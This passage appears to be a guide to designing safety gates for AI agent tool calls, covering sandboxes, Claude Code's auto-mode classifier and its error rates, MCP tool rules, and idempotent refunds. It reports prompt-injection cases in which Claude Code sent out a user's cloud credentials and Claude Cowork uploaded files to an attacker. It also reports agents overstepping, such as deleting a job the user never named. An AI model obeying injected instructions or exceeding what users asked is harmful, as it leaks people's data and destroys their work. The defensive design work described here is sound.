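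A sandbox works even if both the model and the user make a mistake. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. Blocking the outside address would have prevented this, but checking whether the user had asked for it would not have, because the request did come from the user.

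A list of approved addresses can itself be a weakness, because each address gives access to everything the service there can do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's API. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the API's address was on the list. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry anyone else's key.

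The shop would have the same problem if it allowed a coding agent to reach its payment company. A sandbox that let the agent look up a payment couldn't stop it from refunding one, so the shop would have to give the agent credentials that don't allow refunds.

### A second model as the judge

Some useful commands have to reach outside the sandbox. For these, Anthropic built auto mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. It sorts calls into three groups:

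1. Reads, searches and anything covered by the user's narrower allow rules run immediately.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the developer can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. A classifier, which is a second language model, judges everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside tools.

This is close to Willison's design, except that a model replaces the person in the third group. The second group can be undone only if the developer has saved the earlier version. Anthropic later began showing the classifier whether a project contained unsaved changes before the agent ran a command that could discard them.

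The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier, and removes tool results because they may contain prompt injection. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. But this means the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up an ID or made it up.

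In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user never said which job.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic tuned this stage to block when in doubt. A second stage reasons through the calls that the first one flagged. If it also blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

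Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Error | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked an ordinary call | 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an overeager action | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed an attempt to leak data | 1,000 invented attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is about nine actions. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that somebody refused or flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

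In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's saved history.

### What a gate does to 10,000 calls

Suppose 10,000 calls reach the classifier and 20 of them are harmful. The number 20 is invented, since nobody has published a real rate. If the harmful calls are overeager actions like those in Anthropic's sample, the full classifier gives these results:

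```
good calls stopped:     9,980 × 0.004 = about 40
harmful calls that run:    20 × 0.17  = about 3.4
```

| Gate | Good calls stopped | Harmful calls that run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| First stage alone | 848 | 1.3 |
| Both stages | 40 | 3.4 |

The second stage avoids blocking about 800 harmless calls but lets two more harmful ones through. About seven in ten of the calls it still blocks are harmless. This is tolerable because an agent usually finds another way when a call is wrongly blocked, whereas a person who had to review every blocked call might soon start approving them without checking.

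Reviewers who performed like the paid testers would let about 17 of 20 harmful calls run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in that experiment (89%), and at that rate it would let about two of 20 run. The testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw just a few requests a day might catch more of what the classifier missed, but the experiment didn't test that.

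Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and users in the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

These rates don't measure how bad each mistake is. Three harmful calls in 10,000 might be acceptable if they overwrite scratch files, but not if one deletes a production database. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

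The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to get past the gate. Willison argued in 2023 that a filter that catches 99% of prompt injections is useless, because attackers will find the 1% it misses. Anthropic's figures from a test by the security company Gray Swan support his argument. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

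In a later test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against newer Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had very little left to stop. Blocking 17 of 20 harmful calls is clearly useful against accidents, so "worth nothing" is too strong there. For attacks, the shop should assume that one will eventually get through and limit the damage it can do.

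### What MCP requires and what it recommends

Claude Code's gates are one company's design. MCP has rules for any application that connects to tool servers through it. Model Context Protocol's overview explains that words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" have their formal meaning only in capitals. "MUST" marks a requirement, while "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, contains these rules:

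| Rule | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A person can refuse a tool call | Caller | Recommended |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Caller | Recommended |
| Show the user the arguments before the call | Caller | Recommended |
| Distrust a server's labels unless the server is trusted | Caller | Required |
| Validate inputs and control access | Tool server | Required |

The overview also says that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), has the same sentence. Under a strict reading, the lower-case "must" isn't binding, so an application can run every call without asking and still meet the formal requirements. According to the overview, the protocol can't enforce consent anyway.

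The labels are four optional hints that a server can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. If a server leaves them out, the caller should assume that the tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call twice, and deals with outside parties. In 2023, swyx, the Latent Space host, similarly suggested marking each function as reversible or as needing a person's approval.

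The Model Context Protocol project points out in a blog post (2026) that a server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. If a caller skips confirmation for anything labelled read-only, that tool will run without a prompt. The shop can rely on labels from a server it runs itself. With anyone else's server, it should decide for itself what each tool can do, and restrict the server's access in case that judgement is wrong.

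Labels on individual tools also miss dangerous combinations. The post cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be safe alone, but a model that has read a malicious note from a seller could use both to email the seller those records.

### Sorting calls by what they change

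Willison's rule becomes a procedure that the shop can apply to each tool before declaring it:

1. If the tool only reads, run the call immediately, using an account that can see only what this user may see.
2. If it changes something the shop can fully restore, save the old value, run the call and offer an undo.
3. If the change would be permanent, see whether a delay can make it reversible, and queue the call if so.
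4. Otherwise, check the shop's rules in code, show a person exactly what will happen and wait for approval.

If the developers aren't sure how a tool behaves, they should treat it as irreversible. The shop's tools might end up like this:

| Tool | Can the shop undo it? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Nothing to undo | Runs it |
| `move_delivery` | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Saves the old date, then runs it |
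| `cancel_order` | Only while the items are still available | Reserves them for an hour before the cancellation becomes final |
| `pay_refund` | Not without the customer's help | Checks the rules and asks for approval |

For `cancel_order`, the delay works much like the one Railway added after the PocketOS deletion. A customer who only wanted to know whether she could cancel would see the message and have an hour to object. But an undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Undoing 5,000 changed delivery dates is also much harder than undoing one, so the program should limit how many changes a single conversation can make.

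Approval has to come from someone with the authority to give it. The customer can confirm that she wants A-1042 cancelled, because it is her order, but a member of staff still has to approve any exception to the refund period.

The prompt should also describe the result in plain words, just as the shop's managers need more than an SQL statement. Claude Cowork's users, like those managers, often aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic relies on fixed limits there instead.

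### Running an approved call only once

An approved call can still do harm if it runs twice. Suppose the shop's program requests a refund of 48 euros, and the payment company pays it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The program gets an error and tries again, or the model writes a second call, and the customer receives 96 euros.

Some calls are safe to repeat. Setting the delivery date to 15 June twice has the same effect as setting it once. Programmers call such operations idempotent. A refund isn't idempotent, so the shop needs a way to recognise a repeated request. The usual solution is a key, a unique label for the one refund that the person approved:

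```python
def refund_once(approval_id, order_id, amount):
    saved = refunds.get_or_create(
        approval_id, order_id=order_id, amount=amount)
    if (saved.order_id, saved.amount) != (order_id, amount):
        return "error: this approval was for a different refund"
    if saved.status != "paid":
        payments.refund(order_id, amount,
                        idempotency_key=approval_id)
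        saved.mark_paid()
    return "refund paid"
```

The program creates `approval_id` when the person clicks the button, and the model never supplies it. If the same approval arrives again after the refund has gone through, the function only reports that the shop has already paid. If the first reply was lost, the function contacts the payment company again with the same key. This retry is safe only if the payment company also checks the key and refuses to pay twice.

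The model's `call_id` wouldn't work as the key, because a second call from the model has a new one. MCP's request IDs wouldn't work either, because MCP requires a new ID when a caller repeats a tool call to add information the server asked for. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the protocol no longer has sessions, so a server can't use those to connect the two requests. The key therefore has to be sent with the call's ordinary arguments.

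A key prevents one approval from triggering two refunds, but a second approval for the same order could still trigger another. The program should therefore also check that the total refunded never exceeds what the customer paid.

### Do gates cost too much speed?

Developers who build autonomous agents often regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, according to the Model Context Protocol project's post. Their objection is reasonable because an agent that stops every minute for approval can't work overnight, and frequent prompts evidently don't make people careful. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes. But keen developers may have adopted auto mode first, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

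Approval prompts are hardest to justify when the program asks about every call. If a developer spends five seconds on each of 10,000 prompts, that takes almost 14 hours. If only 100 of the calls are irreversible and the program asks about just those, the developer can spend a full minute on each and finish in under two hours. This only works if the program correctly identifies the irreversible calls.

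Relying on a sandbox alone makes sense when code runs on a copy of a project that the developer can throw away. A refund takes effect outside the sandbox, so the shop also needs a gate for `pay_refund`. The extra click is a small inconvenience for a customer who is already waiting for her money.

### When the provider runs the tool

If the provider runs a tool on its own servers, the provider decides what runs during the request. For example, code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says its concern there is protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers separate from each other. Those protections don't enforce the shop's refund rules, so the shop's own systems still have to.

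In auto mode, the command runs on the developer's own computer, but Anthropic's classifier decides whether to allow it. Anthropic also supplies the agent and most of the evidence that the classifier works. The developer's company can still add "hard deny" rules, which block an action even when a user asks for it.
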